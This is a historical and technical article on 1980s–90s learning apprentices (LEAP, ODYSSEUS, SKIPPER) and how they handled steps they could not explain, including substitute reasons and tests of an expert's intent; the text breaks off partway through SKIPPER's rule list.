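# What learning apprentices did when they could not explain an expert's action

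## How learning apprentices explained an expert's steps, and how explanation could fail

A learning apprentice is an interactive program that acquires knowledge by observing and analyzing the steps its users take in their ordinary work. Artificial intelligence researchers built these programs in the 1980s and 1990s for tasks such as circuit design and medical diagnosis. Each program started with a domain theory, the facts and rules it could use to reason about its subject. When an expert took a step, the program looked for an explanation, meaning a chain of inferences from the domain theory to the conclusion that the step was correct or served a goal. If it found one, it generalized the explanation into a rule for later problems.

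Learning apprentices rarely had domain theories good enough to explain every step an expert took. In an explanation failure, the program found no acceptable explanation for an observed step, and its designers had to decide what it should do next. Every choice risked losing the expert's intent, meaning the goal and reason behind the step, even if the program got a usable rule from it.

### The problem the programs were meant to solve

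An expert system reaches a specialist's conclusions by applying a large body of rules, which its builders usually got by asking the specialist. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, called the need for experts to put their methods into words a bottleneck in building such systems. Another difficulty, Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) argued in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, is that the person who codes the knowledge has to foresee every task and situation in which the program may need it, which is close to impossible in a complex subject.

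Some tools of the time tried to improve interviews with experts. *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, by Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, described several from a 1985 conference, including MORE, which questioned an expert about faults, symptoms and tests and built a model of the subject from the answers. Learning apprentices avoided most of the interview by watching the expert use a problem-solving program and learning from what the expert contributed, though they could still interrupt with a question when they got stuck. One example was *LEAP* (1985), by Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, an apprentice for circuit design. Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins thought the focus on apprentices was perhaps the most significant new development at the conference, though more in method than in science.

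A learning apprentice watches an expert work and uses its domain theory to explain the steps, so the expert doesn't have to. The explanations, and whatever the apprentice learns from them, depend on how good that theory is.

### One explained example in place of many

Most learning programs of the time generalized by comparing many examples of a concept and keeping whatever they had in common. Danyluk (1989), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*, shows how this goes wrong. The program receives a blue cup of Andrea's and a red cup of Anne's, both ceramic, and a blue ceramic object of Harry's that has no handle and is not a cup. It drops colour and owner, which vary between the cups. It keeps the handle, the flat bottom and the concavity, but also "ceramic", because both cups happened to be ceramic. More examples would correct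 this, but the method has no means of identifying material as irrelevant.

Explanation-based learning takes one example and a domain theory and asks why the example belongs to the concept. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave the standard account, in which an explanation is strictly a proof. Their cup case starts from a definition by function: a cup is an object that is liftable, stable and an open vessel. The domain theory connects these functions to visible structure with three rules:

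- If an object is light and has a handle, it is liftable.
- If an object has a flat bottom, it is stable.
- If an object has a concavity that points upward, it is an open vessel.

The example is a particular cup that is light, belongs to Edgar, and has a colour, a handle, a flat bottom and an upward concavity. The program first proves that this object is a cup by applying the three rules and then the definition. Next it keeps only the features that the proof used, which leaves out the owner and the colour. It then replaces the particular object with a variable to get the general rule that any x that is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward concavity is a cup. A vision system can apply this rule directly, but not the definition by function.

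Swapping names for variables is enough for cups but not in general. Mitchell and colleagues also have a program learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. The example is a box of volume 1 and density 0.1 on an end table. The theory contains a rule that weight is volume times density, a default weight of 5 for end tables, and a rule that a lighter object may sit on a heavier one. So the box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, and the proof goes through. To generalize, the program works backward from the goal through each rule in the proof and collects the conditions that rule needs. "x is lighter than y" becomes "the weight of x is less than the weight of y", and that becomes

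volume(x) × density(x) < 5, where y is an end table.

The description of the box included no such product. A program that only compared examples would have had to consider a vast number of simpler, irrelevant features before reaching this one.

The same method works for steps as well as objects. The concept to learn becomes "problems in which this step is useful". LEX2, a program for symbolic integration, explained that moving the constant out of ∫7x² dx helps because the power rule can solve the remaining integral. By working backward through both operations, it learned to take the step when integrating a constant times a power of x, with any exponent except −1, where the power rule fails.

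Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a program that proves everything from its theory learns nothing that the theory did not already imply. Star (1987), in *Theory-Based Inductive Learning*, compares the result to completing a proof in mathematics. Such learning can still be valuable, since the rules of chess imply the best strategy but nobody can find it just by reading them. An expert's example helps because checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, gives the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A program can easily verify a finished board but may search a long time for one of its own. An apprentice becomes faster by learning from the steps it can explain, but the method does not help with the steps it cannot explain, which are where the expert is most likely to be using knowledge that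 the program lacks.

### How a theory fails

Mitchell and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds. An incomplete theory lacks some facts or rules that an explanation needs. For example, no theory of economics will prove why a given stock doubled in a year. In an intractable theory, a proof exists but takes too much computation to find, such as a proof from the rules of chess that a particular opening move leads to a win or a draw. An inconsistent theory yields contradictory conclusions. The stacking theory is inconsistent because it assigns an end table a weight of 5 but also calculates weight as density times volume, so the table gets two weights if it is given a density and volume that do not multiply to 5.

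A theory may also be weak, consisting of loose associations that can make a conclusion plausible but cannot prove it. A weak theory of economics is at least enough to show that a company's cash on hand is relevant to its share price and that its president's middle initial is not. Patrick Winston's program ANALOGY used this kind of theory. It had no general rules about handles, only stored descriptions of familiar things with notes on what caused what. It concluded that a cup's handle made it liftable because a suitcase's handle did, and that its flat bottom made it stable because a brick's did. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the program then generalized as if each of these notes reflected a universal rule, which its knowledge did not justify.

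Rajamoney and DeJong found that the three categories overlapped too much to be useful. A contradiction may come from a wrong rule or from the lack of a rule that would have blocked one of the two conclusions. Simplifications that make a theory tractable can also make it inconsistent. The two researchers therefore divided incompleteness into missing knowledge and knowledge that is too coarse, and inconsistency into wrong rules and missing blocking rules. Then they asked what a program would detect while trying to build an explanation.

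| What happens during explanation | What is wrong with the theory |
|---|---|
| The chain of inferences has a gap | A rule or fact is missing |
| The program can explain both a conclusion and its opposite | A rule is wrong, or a rule that would defeat one side is missing |
| Several explanations fit where only one can be true | The knowledge is too coarse to choose between them |
| The search runs out of time among too many paths | The knowledge is too coarse to pick a path |
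| The search runs out of time on a chain of too many small links | The theory is too fine-grained to use |

Explanation could fail when a program found several complete explanations and could not tell which was right. In Rajamoney and DeJong's example, somebody heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second, cold container. The program's theory covers boiling, pressure, the flow of vapour and condensation, but not which of the two liquids boils first. So the program builds three explanations, in which the unknown liquid is alcohol, water or a mixture of both, and each fully accounts for what it observed. Rajamoney and DeJong propose an experiment to identify the liquid.

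Worse, a program can find a single explanation without difficulty and still learn a wrong rule. DeJong and Mooney imagine a cup with a suitcase handle arching over the top, like a small pail. It passes the proof for liftability, but nobody can comfortably drink from it while holding the handle. Adding "drinkable from" to the definition is not enough by itself, because the two requirements interact, and a program that checked every such interaction would take far too long over one cup. They would let the program learn the bad rule and, after the first failure, go back through the proof to repair the part responsible. This works where failures are noticeable and do little harm, but it does not help with a rule that gives acceptable results for the wrong reason.

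A program's fallback is what it does after an explanation fails. The simplest fallback is to learn nothing from the step, as LEAP did when it could not verify one. Another is repair, which changes the domain theory so that the failed explanation succeeds. ODYSSEUS was built around repair. Protos asked its teacher, and other programs reasoned by analogy or looked for regularities across many cases.

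### Whether a step works, and why the expert chose it

An explanation of an expert's step can show that the step works, meaning it is correct and serves a goal, or it can show why the expert chose it. A proof from a domain theory shows only that the step works, though it is easy to read it as also showing why the expert chose it.

In Ellman's introductory example, a student learns the card game hearts by looking over a teacher's shoulder. Each heart taken adds a penalty point. Someone leads the eight of hearts, and the teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose a trick with hearts in it, that high cards are dangerous to keep, and that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose. From this the student derives a rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card that is guaranteed to lose. The argument is sound,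 but nobody has asked the teacher whether it was the reason for playing the seven.

Suppose the teacher was only following a habit of going just under the winning card, without considering later tricks. The seven is still the right card, but the student's argument is now a substitute reason, one that justifies the step but is not the reason the expert acted on. When hearts are led and the teacher has none left, the student's rule selects a high card of another suit, while the habit does not determine which card to play.

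Some programs did try to infer the purpose of each step. Silver's LP, which Ellman also describes, learned to solve algebraic equations. It took the conditions that the next step required, removed those that already held before the current step, and treated the rest as the current step's purpose. This is often a good guess, but it relies only on the order of the steps. If a step met a condition of the next one by accident, LP would still treat meeting that condition as the solver's purpose.

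DeJong and Mooney deliberately took the opposite approach and wanted their apprentice to correct what it observed. If an expert shapes the glass for a light bulb wastefully and the theory contains a better procedure, the learned rule should contain the better one. This is sensible for improving performance, provided the theory is right about the waste. If the expert had a reason that is missing from the theory, the program will discard the part it most needed to learn.

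Among theoretical treatments, Star's comes closest to addressing this difficulty. An example may have several valid proofs, and which one explains it depends on the context in which someone asks why. Explanation-based learning takes the context from the proof it built for the training example. This is a reasonable way to discard irrelevant facts, such as the flatness of two surfaces when the concern is that one box will crush another. But the proof is the program's, not the expert's, and the context of an expert's choice includes the alternatives the expert rejected, which an observer usually does not see.

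When the theory is complete and correct, it hardly matters whether the explanation matches the expert's actual reason, since the proof guarantees the rule either way. But fallbacks are only used when the theory is imperfect. The proof then no longer guarantees the rule, and the expert's actual reason may contain the missing condition on when to take the step.

### Three tests of intent

Three tests can show whether a fallback kept the expert's intent:

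1. Independent match: the program's reason agrees with one that the expert gave without having seen it.
2. Acceptance: the expert, when shown the program's reason, agrees with it.
3. Prediction: the reason correctly predicts the expert's later actions, or the outcomes of later cases.

It is easy to get an expert to accept an explanation and easy to read too much into that acceptance, because the expert can approve a displayed reason as a good one for the step without checking whether it was the reason they acted on. The hearts teacher would very likely accept the student's account, and might even prefer it to his own.

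Predicting a step's outcome helps test whether the step works. All three accounts of the distillation predict that the liquid in the second container will rise, and an experiment that showed which account is true would still not show what the person who lit the burner wanted. Predicting the expert's actions gives better evidence of the expert's reasons, but its strength depends on the cases. The student's rule and the teacher's habit agree on every trick in which the teacher can follow suit, so even many correct predictions on those tricks would not show which one explains the teacher's play. Only cases in which rival reasons lead to different steps can show which reason the expert had, and a designer has to think of the rival reasons before looking for such cases.

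Independent match is the most direct of the three, but a mismatch is not always the program's fault, because the expert's stated reason may be a textbook reason or a reconstruction after the fact. It also takes the most work to obtain. Someone has to get the expert to state a reason for each step before the program shows its own, and apprentices were built to spare experts that work.

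## Refusing to learn from a step that could not be verified: LEAP, 1985 to 1993

LEAP was a learning apprentice for integrated circuit designers, and it learned only from circuits it could prove correct. Mitchell and colleagues described it in 1985 while they were still building it, and Steinberg (1987), one of its three designers, reported that a first version was almost complete. LEAP worked alongside a design aid called VEXED (VLSI Expert Editor), where VLSI means putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip. What LEAP could learn depended on how VEXED divided the work between the designer and the program.

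### How a designer's edit became an example

A session with VEXED starts from a specification of what a circuit module must do. The designer picks a module, and VEXED lists the rules that apply to it. Each rule shows one way to break the module into smaller connected modules. For example, if a module's output at one time depends on an input from an earlier time, one rule would split it into a memory that holds the earlier value and a second module that uses it. In Steinberg's sample session, the module was one cell of a memory that a computer searches by content, and eight rules applied. The designer chose the memory rule, and VEXED then listed the two new modules as the next to refine.

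The designer could also ignore all the suggestions and draw a refinement by hand. This was likely to happen often, because VEXED had only about 50 rules. They covered a few latches, which are circuits that hold a bit, and most of the standard ways to build Boolean functions in NMOS, the chip technology VEXED was written for. Steinberg estimated that a version useful to working designers would need fewer than 1,000 rules.

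LEAP learned only from refinements that designers made by hand when VEXED's rules did not satisfy them. In each example, the module's specification was the problem and the designer's circuit was the solution.

### From a proof to a rule

LEAP first had to verify that the designer's circuit met the specification. Its best-known example uses NOR gates, which output true only when both of their inputs are false. Suppose a module has four inputs and must compute

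(A or B) and (C or D).

The obvious circuit has two OR gates that feed an AND gate. The designer draws three NOR gates instead. The first takes A and B, the second takes C and D, and the third takes the outputs of the other two.

Verification works forward through the drawing. The first gate computes not (A or B) and the second computes not (C or D). The third gate therefore computes

not (not (A or B) or not (C or D)).

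De Morgan's law states that the negation of an "or" is the "and" of the negations. The double negations cancel, which leaves (A or B) and (C or D), as the specification requires. These steps are LEAP's explanation of the designer's circuit.

LEAP went back through the proof to find the most general problem that the same circuit solves, so that what it learned would apply beyond this one module. It used the method that Mitchell and colleagues later set out in general form with the cup and the box. This method, back-propagation of constraints, is unrelated to the back-propagation used to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works out what each gate requires of the signals that reach it. The proof holds whether A, B, C and D are raw inputs of the module or Boolean signals computed by other circuits. The resulting rule is that if a module must compute (W or X) and (Y or Z), for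 any Boolean signals W, X, Y and Z, one way to refine it is to use three NOR gates connected in this pattern.

Some of the constraints are electrical as well as logical. VEXED described a signal by its value, timing and encoding (the voltages that stand for true and false). In the memory cell of Steinberg's session, the output had to represent true as 0 volts and false as a high-impedance state, in which the circuit stops driving the wire. Three ordinary NOR gates would compute the right function but fail this specification, because a NOR gate drives its output for both values. A general rule has to include such conditions, or it will recommend the circuit where it does not work.

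VEXED already contained a program called CRITTER that did both kinds of reasoning. It could work out a description of a module's outputs from its inputs, and it could work out what the inputs must satisfy to meet a requirement on an output. It could also check whether a signal met its specification.

### What refusal protected and what it cost

If LEAP could not prove that a circuit was correct, it learned nothing from it. It did not check whether the designer had made a mistake or its own theory was incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because students could use the same system as experts without adding their mistakes to its rules. A program that generalized from whatever its users drew would need someone to vet the users or the rules.

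The protection depends on the theory, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged. A circuit can satisfy a proof about Boolean values and still fail on the chip because of effects the theory leaves out. Their example was parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge by wires and transistors, which slows signals down. If the theory ignores it, LEAP can verify a circuit that is too slow to work and turn it into a general rule, which spreads the error to every module the rule matches.

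Refusal also throws away good designs, most obviously circuits that work because of the same neglected effects. Designers sometimes store a bit briefly as charge on a transistor's gate, with no feedback loop to hold it. This is a standard technique, but a program whose theory omits capacitance cannot show that the bit persists, so it must reject the circuit. The same omission lets some bad circuits through, but the rejected good ones are more instructive because they contain something that the expert knows and the program's theory lacks.

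Steinberg's account of VEXED suggests two more reasons why proofs would be hard to get. A proof needs a specification to check against, and the specification language was poor at describing circuits whose output depends on the entire history of their inputs. Propagating constraints was also slow, taking five to ten minutes on a Xerox workstation after every refinement of a full adder of about 20 modules. Steinberg hoped to reduce this time with better code, a faster or parallel machine, or less propagation. Until then, any limit on computing time would leave some correct circuits unverified.

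When a proof failed, LEAP also could not tell whether a student had drawn a wrong circuit, an expert had drawn an unusual one, or the calculation had run too long. It would learn no rule in any of these cases. An expert's unusual circuit is the most valuable thing an apprentice could observe, and LEAP's designers accepted losing it so that they could trust the rules LEAP did learn.

### A correct circuit and a preferred one

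A successful proof still left out why the designer had chosen the circuit. In NMOS, the module above could be built from two OR gates and an AND gate, which take 15 transistors because each gate is a three-transistor NOR or NAND followed by a two-transistor inverter. The three NOR gates take nine. A single compound gate followed by an inverter takes seven, but it places transistors in series, which tends to make a gate slower. All three circuits compute the same function, so the same kind of proof succeeds for each. A designer might choose the three NOR gates to save area compared with the first circuit, to avoid the series transistors in the third, or because they already had a tested layout of a NOR gate.

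LEAP's designers separated knowledge of how a module can be built from knowledge of which way to build it, and claimed only that LEAP's proofs taught it the first kind. VEXED's rules had the same limit. Steinberg calls them the "legal moves" of circuit design, which need not be optimal or even preferred, and leaves the choice among them to the user. He also favors the separation for a practical reason. Because the rules contain no information about when to use them, it is relatively easy to infer new ones by watching designers refine modules by hand.

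Unlike most observers, LEAP had access to many of the alternatives the expert rejected, because VEXED had just listed them on the screen. If a designer turned down eight legal refinements and drew a ninth, that was evidence that the designer preferred the ninth, at least for this module. The correctness proof did not use this evidence.

A class trial showed how much the missing knowledge mattered, though it tested VEXED rather than LEAP. About ten teams of students in a chip design course used VEXED for a homework assignment, each designing one of three circuits about the size of a full adder. Around half of the class came from electrical engineering and had no background in artificial intelligence. The teams specified and designed their circuits, except for a few stopped by bugs in the program. But some of the circuits were "wildly sub-optimal", with many more transistors than necessary,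 because the students had chosen refinements that were legal but poor.

Steinberg attributes this partly to inexperience and partly to the rules, since students complained that they could not tell from the descriptions what each rule did. He designed much better circuits with VEXED than they did, but he had to think very hard because each choice limited later ones in ways the program did not show. VEXED did not represent the goals and plans behind a design, so it could not advise on strategy.

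If a student in the trial had drawn a wasteful but correct refinement by hand, it would have passed LEAP's verification and become a rule. The harm would be limited, since the rule would only add an option to the list without recommending it. But the students already had trouble choosing from a list drawn from 50 rules, and adding more correct options would make the choice harder without giving them any basis for it.

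### Learning preferences from determinations

An apprentice that refused to learn any preference it could not prove would learn almost none. A theory that can prove which circuit a good designer would choose in every situation is much harder to write than a theory of Boolean logic for proving circuits correct. Mahadevan and colleagues addressed this in a 1993 paper on LEAP by using determinations, which are statements that some factors fix an outcome, without specifying the outcome.

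Determination rules came from work on analogy. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, used the term for the knowledge a reasoner needs to justify generalizing from a single instance. Mahadevan (1989), in *Using Determinations in EBL*, then proposed determinations as a solution to incomplete theories in explanation-based learning. The standard example is that nationality determines language. Someone who knows this does not yet know what language Americans speak. But if they learn that John is American and speaks English, they can conclude that all Americans speak English, and can ignore John's height and employer.

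A determination is like a table with headings but no entries. Each example fills in an entry, supplying a fact that the theory lacked.

For circuits, the determination might be that a module's function and the designer's priority, saving area or saving time, together determine the preferred refinement. The designer of the earlier module wants to save area and draws three NOR gates. The program cannot prove that this is the best choice, but it can infer that designers with this priority prefer three NOR gates to the listed alternatives for modules with this function. The correctness proof could not have produced this rule about preference.

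Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, worked out how many examples such learning takes. The PAC model (for "probably approximately correct") asks how many random examples a learner needs to be confident that its answers are mostly right. If there are c nationalities and l languages, this many examples are enough:

(1/ε) × (c × l × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

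Here ε is the share of errors the learner may make, and δ is the risk of exceeding that share. With 10 nationalities, 5 languages, 10% errors and a 5% risk, the formula gives about 377 examples, regardless of the number of people. Without the determination, the learner has to treat each possible description of a person separately. If there are about a million descriptions, it needs over 36 million examples, which amounts to learning each case by rote.

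A designer can use these results to judge whether the gap in a theory is small enough for examples to fill, but small changes in the wording of a determination make a large difference. For example, a determination might state that any two people who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages. If Giuseppe is both Italian and American, then everyone from either country must speak both Italian and English. The same problem arises in circuit design when a module must be both small and fast. Under the same strict wording, that one module would force every small module and every fast module with the same function to have the same refinement.

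Under a looser wording, two people speak the same languages if they have exactly the same set of nationalities. This avoids the problem but can need far more examples, because every combination of nationalities has its own entry. An even looser wording, under which people who share a nationality have at least one language in common, is too weak to make learning feasible, however few nationalities there are. Mahadevan and Tadepalli found in an earlier paper, *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories*, that only two of the five strict kinds of determination they studied could be learned efficiently in general. The negative results are for the worst case, so a particular stream of examples may be easier to learn from.

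Strict determinations also describe designers poorly, because designers make exceptions. Mahadevan and Tadepalli show that learning remains feasible if the exceptions are few. In one version, the program must see the same choice several times under the same conditions before it generalizes, which protects against a single slip or whim. This requires more examples from the expert, but it provides some of the assurance about preferences that verification provided about correctness.

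Determinations get closer to the designer's intent than a proof of correctness does, because the learned rule at least includes what the designer was trying to save. But that reason comes from whoever wrote the determination, not from the designer the program observed. If the designer drew NOR gates because a tested layout was available, the program would still attribute the choice to area, and the rule would contain the wrong reason. A later example can reveal the mistake if the same designer, with the same function and priority, draws something else. The two examples then contradict the determination, so it must be missing some factor. The contradiction does not identify that factor, and without a contradiction the program has no evidence against the reason its theory supplied.

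## Repairing the theory until the expert's action made sense: ODYSSEUS, 1985 to 1994

David Wilkins and colleagues began ODYSSEUS, a learning apprentice for medical diagnosis, in the mid-1980s. Unlike LEAP, which discarded steps it could not verify, ODYSSEUS tried to learn from them. When it could not explain why a physician had asked a question, it assumed that its domain theory was missing a medical fact the physician knew. It then worked out what that fact might be and proposed adding it.

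An older program, TEIRESIAS (1979), had already repaired the knowledge of expert systems. *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Donoho and Wilkins, 1994) divides such a repair into detecting that something is missing, finding out roughly where, and constructing the repair. TEIRESIAS consulted the expert on all three, but an apprentice has to manage by watching. Donoho and Wilkins compare the apprentice to a medical student who watches a doctor question a patient. The student can usually tell why the doctor asks each question. When he cannot, he realizes that the doctor knows something he does not.

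### Separating the method of diagnosis from the medicine

Most of a diagnostician's visible steps are questions. To explain one, a program needs both medical facts and an account of why diagnosticians ask the questions they do. Expert systems of the 1970s usually mixed the two. MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections, had a meningitis rule that checked that the patient was at least 17 before it considered alcoholism. The age condition kept the program from asking about a child's drinking, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from the conditions based on medical knowledge.

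William Clancey ran into the problem when he tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* traces the idea of such a tutor to Ted Shortliffe, who described it in 1974. The tutor, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. Its successor, NEOMYCIN, kept the procedure for diagnosis separate from the knowledge of diseases, which made the program's behavior easier to explain. The procedure consisted of general tasks that didn't mention any disease, such as deciding which hypotheses are worth considering, telling them apart, testing one and finding out a fact.

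ODYSSEUS used strategy knowledge of this kind to interpret what a physician did. In his doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems*, Wilkins (1987) says the work's main achievement was to show that an explicit strategy for a whole class of problems, such as diagnosis, can be the basis for learning the facts of one subject, such as medicine. The strategy supplies the form of an explanation, so a gap in the explanation indicates what kind of medical fact could fill it.

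The thesis also presents ODYSSEUS as the first demonstration that one technique can transfer expertise both into and out of a knowledge base. A step the program cannot explain points to a gap in its own medical knowledge when it is watching an expert, and to a gap in the student's knowledge when it has good medical knowledge and is watching a student.

### From a question back to a goal

An explanation in ODYSSEUS ran from the physician's question back to a diagnostic goal. In simplified form, the chain is:

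1. The physician asks whether the patient has finding F.
2. Asking about F makes sense if the physician is applying a medical rule that uses F.
3. Applying the rule makes sense if it bears on hypothesis H, and the physician is testing H.
4. Testing H makes sense if H is one of the diseases still under consideration.

The strategy knowledge provides everything here except the particular F and H. To complete the chain, the program needs the medical fact that F is evidence for H, and H must be under consideration at this point in the case. A question often has several complete explanations because one finding can bear on several diseases, so ODYSSEUS generated a set of possible justifications for each question.

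In 1985, Wilkins and colleagues reported that when the program watched real physicians, 75% of the time the true justification was missing from the set it generated. This is the closest the work on ODYSSEUS came to a test of independent match, since the researchers could count a true justification as missing only if they had some account of the physician's reason to compare with the program's.

When the justification for a question is missing and the program finds no other, the explanation fails and the program can start looking for a repair. But if another justification happens to fit, the program accepts it and has no sign that anything is wrong. The 75% therefore includes some questions that the program would have misinterpreted without noticing, so it is not a count of opportunities to learn. A better repair method would not help with those questions, because repair starts only after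 an explanation has failed.

### The question about visual problems

In Wilkins's main example, a physician asked whether the patient had visual problems, and ODYSSEUS could not explain the question. The program worked backward from it. The physician might be applying a rule that uses visual problems, perhaps to test for some disease. If that disease was acute meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain, the explanation was complete except that the theory lacked the fact that visual problems are evidence for acute meningitis.

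ODYSSEUS proposed this as the missing fact because adding it completed the chain. Restricting each repair to a single missing fact makes the search practical. If a repair could add two or three facts at once, the program could connect nearly any question to nearly any disease by inventing the intermediate steps, and a failed explanation would no longer help much in locating the gap.

Even if only one fact is missing, several repairs may be possible. Suppose five diseases are under consideration and the theory links none of them to visual problems. Adding a link from any one of the five would explain the question equally well, so the program needs some other way to choose.

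### Who checked the repairs

In the 1985 plan, ODYSSEUS would find a gap in the domain theory and propose a fact to fill it, and the specialist would validate the fact before it entered the theory. This is less work for the specialist than a full interview, because the program has already narrowed the discussion to one fact that arose in one case. But it still interrupts the specialist at every gap, and a new domain theory would have many.

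By 1990 the program did the check itself, using a library of solved cases. It tested statistically whether the cases supported the conjectured link, here whether visual problems were evidence for acute meningitis. It did not accept repairs that failed. The last of the three tasks that TEIRESIAS had left to people no longer needed a specialist.

The library can be a better check on repairs than the specialist. Physicians can hold mistaken beliefs about which findings go with which diseases, and a specialist who validates repairs may confirm the same mistaken belief that prompted the question. Cases in the library can show that the belief is wrong. But the library is a poor guide to rare diseases, which affects the choice among rival repairs. If it has many patients with meningitis and only a few with some other cause of the same symptom, the statistics will favor the meningitis repair regardless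 of what the physician was thinking about.

Both checks determine whether visual problems are evidence for acute meningitis, not why the physician asked the question. The answer can be yes even if the physician asked for a different purpose.

### The disease the physician had in mind

Donoho and Wilkins write that ODYSSEUS required the expert to state at each step which class, or possible diagnosis, he was focusing on. They consider this a drawback because the expert had to articulate his strategy instead of just solving the problem. For the question about visual problems, the physician's recorded focus was subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain.

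The program's conjecture concerned acute meningitis, so in this example ODYSSEUS did not restrict its conjectures to the disease the physician had named, though it may have used the focus in other ways. A simple rule could have imposed this restriction by allowing only repairs that link the finding to the focus. In the imagined case above, that rule would leave one of the five equally good repairs.

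The meningitis link is therefore only partly a substitute reason. If the physician was testing a hypothesis when he asked, the program got the kind of goal right. Its medical reasoning was also close, because both diseases are dangerous, both can cause a severe headache with a stiff neck, and a careful physician would want to exclude both. A physician who names one may also have the other in mind. But the program was wrong about which hypothesis the question was meant to test, and it learned from that part of the explanation.

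The mistake matters even if visual problems are evidence for meningitis. The program could not explain the physician's question, so either its theory did not link visual problems to subarachnoid hemorrhage, or the program had no reason to consider hemorrhage at that point, although the physician did. The meningitis repair fixes neither problem. It also hides the gap, because the program can now explain the same question whenever meningitis is a possibility, and it does not search for missing knowledge when it can explain a question. If a later patient has signs of hemorrhage and none of meningitis, the repaired program still has no reason to ask about the patient's vision.

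Later questions could have helped to distinguish the two reasons. A physician who suspects meningitis will ask about fever, and one who suspects a hemorrhage will ask whether the headache came on within seconds. A question about a stiff neck would not help, because it suits both. To use this evidence, the program has to wait to choose a repair until it has seen more of the session, and it has to assume that the physician pursues one idea at a time.

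### The test on 112 cases

Wilkins's 1990 results come from 112 cases. The program began with a domain theory that diagnosed fewer than a third of them correctly. It first corrected the knowledge already in the theory, then tried to fill the gaps either by apprenticeship or by case-based learning, which uses solved cases without observing anyone.

| Domain theory | Cases correct, of 112 | Share |
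|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 29% |
| After correction | 62 | 55% |
| After correction and case-based learning | 68 | 61% |
| After correction and apprenticeship | 73 | 65% |

Correcting the theory accounts for 30 of the 41 additional cases that the final program got right. Watching the physician added the other 11, while case-based learning added 6 to the same corrected theory. That five-case difference is too small to settle which method is better. Even if the apprentice got right every case that case-based learning did, plus five more, a sign test would give a probability of about 6% for a split at least that lopsided if the methods were equally good. Any cases that only case-based learning got right would weaken the evidence further.

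The stronger argument for apprenticeship is that ODYSSEUS learned ten items of knowledge from only two cases. The physician reached the wrong diagnosis in one of them, but the case was still useful because the program learned from the physician's questions, not the final diagnosis. A physician can ask sensible questions and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answers. ODYSSEUS could therefore learn from a fallible expert without LEAP's proof of every step, as long as its check on repairs caught the bad ones.

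The physician judged nine of the ten items plausible, so the program mostly did not fill its gaps with medical nonsense. But this only tested whether he accepted the items. He could have found the link between visual problems and meningitis plausible while remembering that he had asked about hemorrhage.

A repair can also be true and still make the program worse. Wilkins's thesis shows that the usual methods of reasoning under uncertainty in expert systems lead to what he calls a sociopathic knowledge base, in which every rule is good when judged alone but some subset of the rules would perform better than the full set. Rules interact, mostly because the programs add up evidence as if each piece were independent. If blurred vision and double vision tend to occur together and each has its own rule, the program may count what is nearly one sign twice. A statistical check on one proposed fact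 at a time cannot detect this.

Wilkins's own results seem to offer an example, but the evidence is inconsistent. He writes that the diagnosis of bacterial meningitis got worse, as one would fear from a program that adds links to a common and serious disease. His tables, however, show 14 of 16 bacterial meningitis cases correct both before and after. The overall totals went up either way.

### When the fault is in the strategy

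According to Donoho and Wilkins, ODYSSEUS assumed that its knowledge of the expert's strategy was complete and correct. The method needs an assumption like this, because an explanation can fail when the program lacks either a medical fact or a strategic reason for asking a question, and the failure looks the same in both cases. The assumption let ODYSSEUS treat every failure as a gap in its medical knowledge.

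A physician might ask about a patient's eyesight because the patient drove to the hospital and will want to drive home, because the question is on a list the physician uses with everyone, or to fill time while waiting for a test result. If the program's strategy knowledge doesn't include the reason, ODYSSEUS will look for a disease that would make the question sensible. The library check may then approve a link between eyesight and that disease, and the program will have learned a true fact that had nothing to do with why the physician asked.

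Donoho and Wilkins also note that because ODYSSEUS observed a human physician whose strategy nobody knew for certain, no one could tell whether its shortcomings came from apprenticeship as a method or from wrong beliefs about how the physician worked.

Levi, Shalin and Perschbacher (1989) faced a version of this problem while working on an assistant for pilots. They wanted the assistant to coordinate its activity with the pilot's, so the two had to share a representation of actions and goals. When the pilot did something unexpected, the system would try to explain it and use the explanation to direct the search for deficiencies in the assistant's knowledge. *Identifying Knowledge Base Deficiencies by Observing User Behavior* presents an approach to finding these deficiencies and some comments on a second problem, how to refine the knowledge that the explaining system itself used.

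ODYSSEUS assumed away the second problem, which is hard because each theory is checked against the other. An unexpected action shows a gap in the assistant's knowledge only if the explaining system is right about pilots, and the evidence about pilots comes from their actions. Substituting a plausible reason for the real one also does more harm in a cockpit than in a library of rules. Suppose a pilot begins an unplanned descent because of a smell of smoke, and the assistant explains it as an attempt to get below turbulence. The descent makes sense either way, but an assistant that acts on its explanation will look for smoother air when the pilot needs the nearest runway.

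### Reading the order of the questions

Donoho and Wilkins built the apprentice SKIPPER to try to do without the stated focus. It learned to classify hearing disorders, and like ODYSSEUS it looked for requests that its rules could not explain. It also used the order of the expert's requests.

In their example, the expert learns that a patient is over 60, then that there is no history of nausea, then that there is no history of exposure to noise. The expert next requests the result of a hearing test by air conduction, which is normal, and then a test of the eardrum's movement, which is of type A. The diagnosis is hearing loss from age. SKIPPER's theory at this point has four rules:

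- A patient over 60 with a history of noise and a type A eardrum test has hearing loss from age and noise.
- A patient not over 60 with a mild loss by air conduction has a hearing loss of unknown cause.
- A patient over 60 with very poor speech recognition and no history of nausea has hearing loss from age and possibly Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear.
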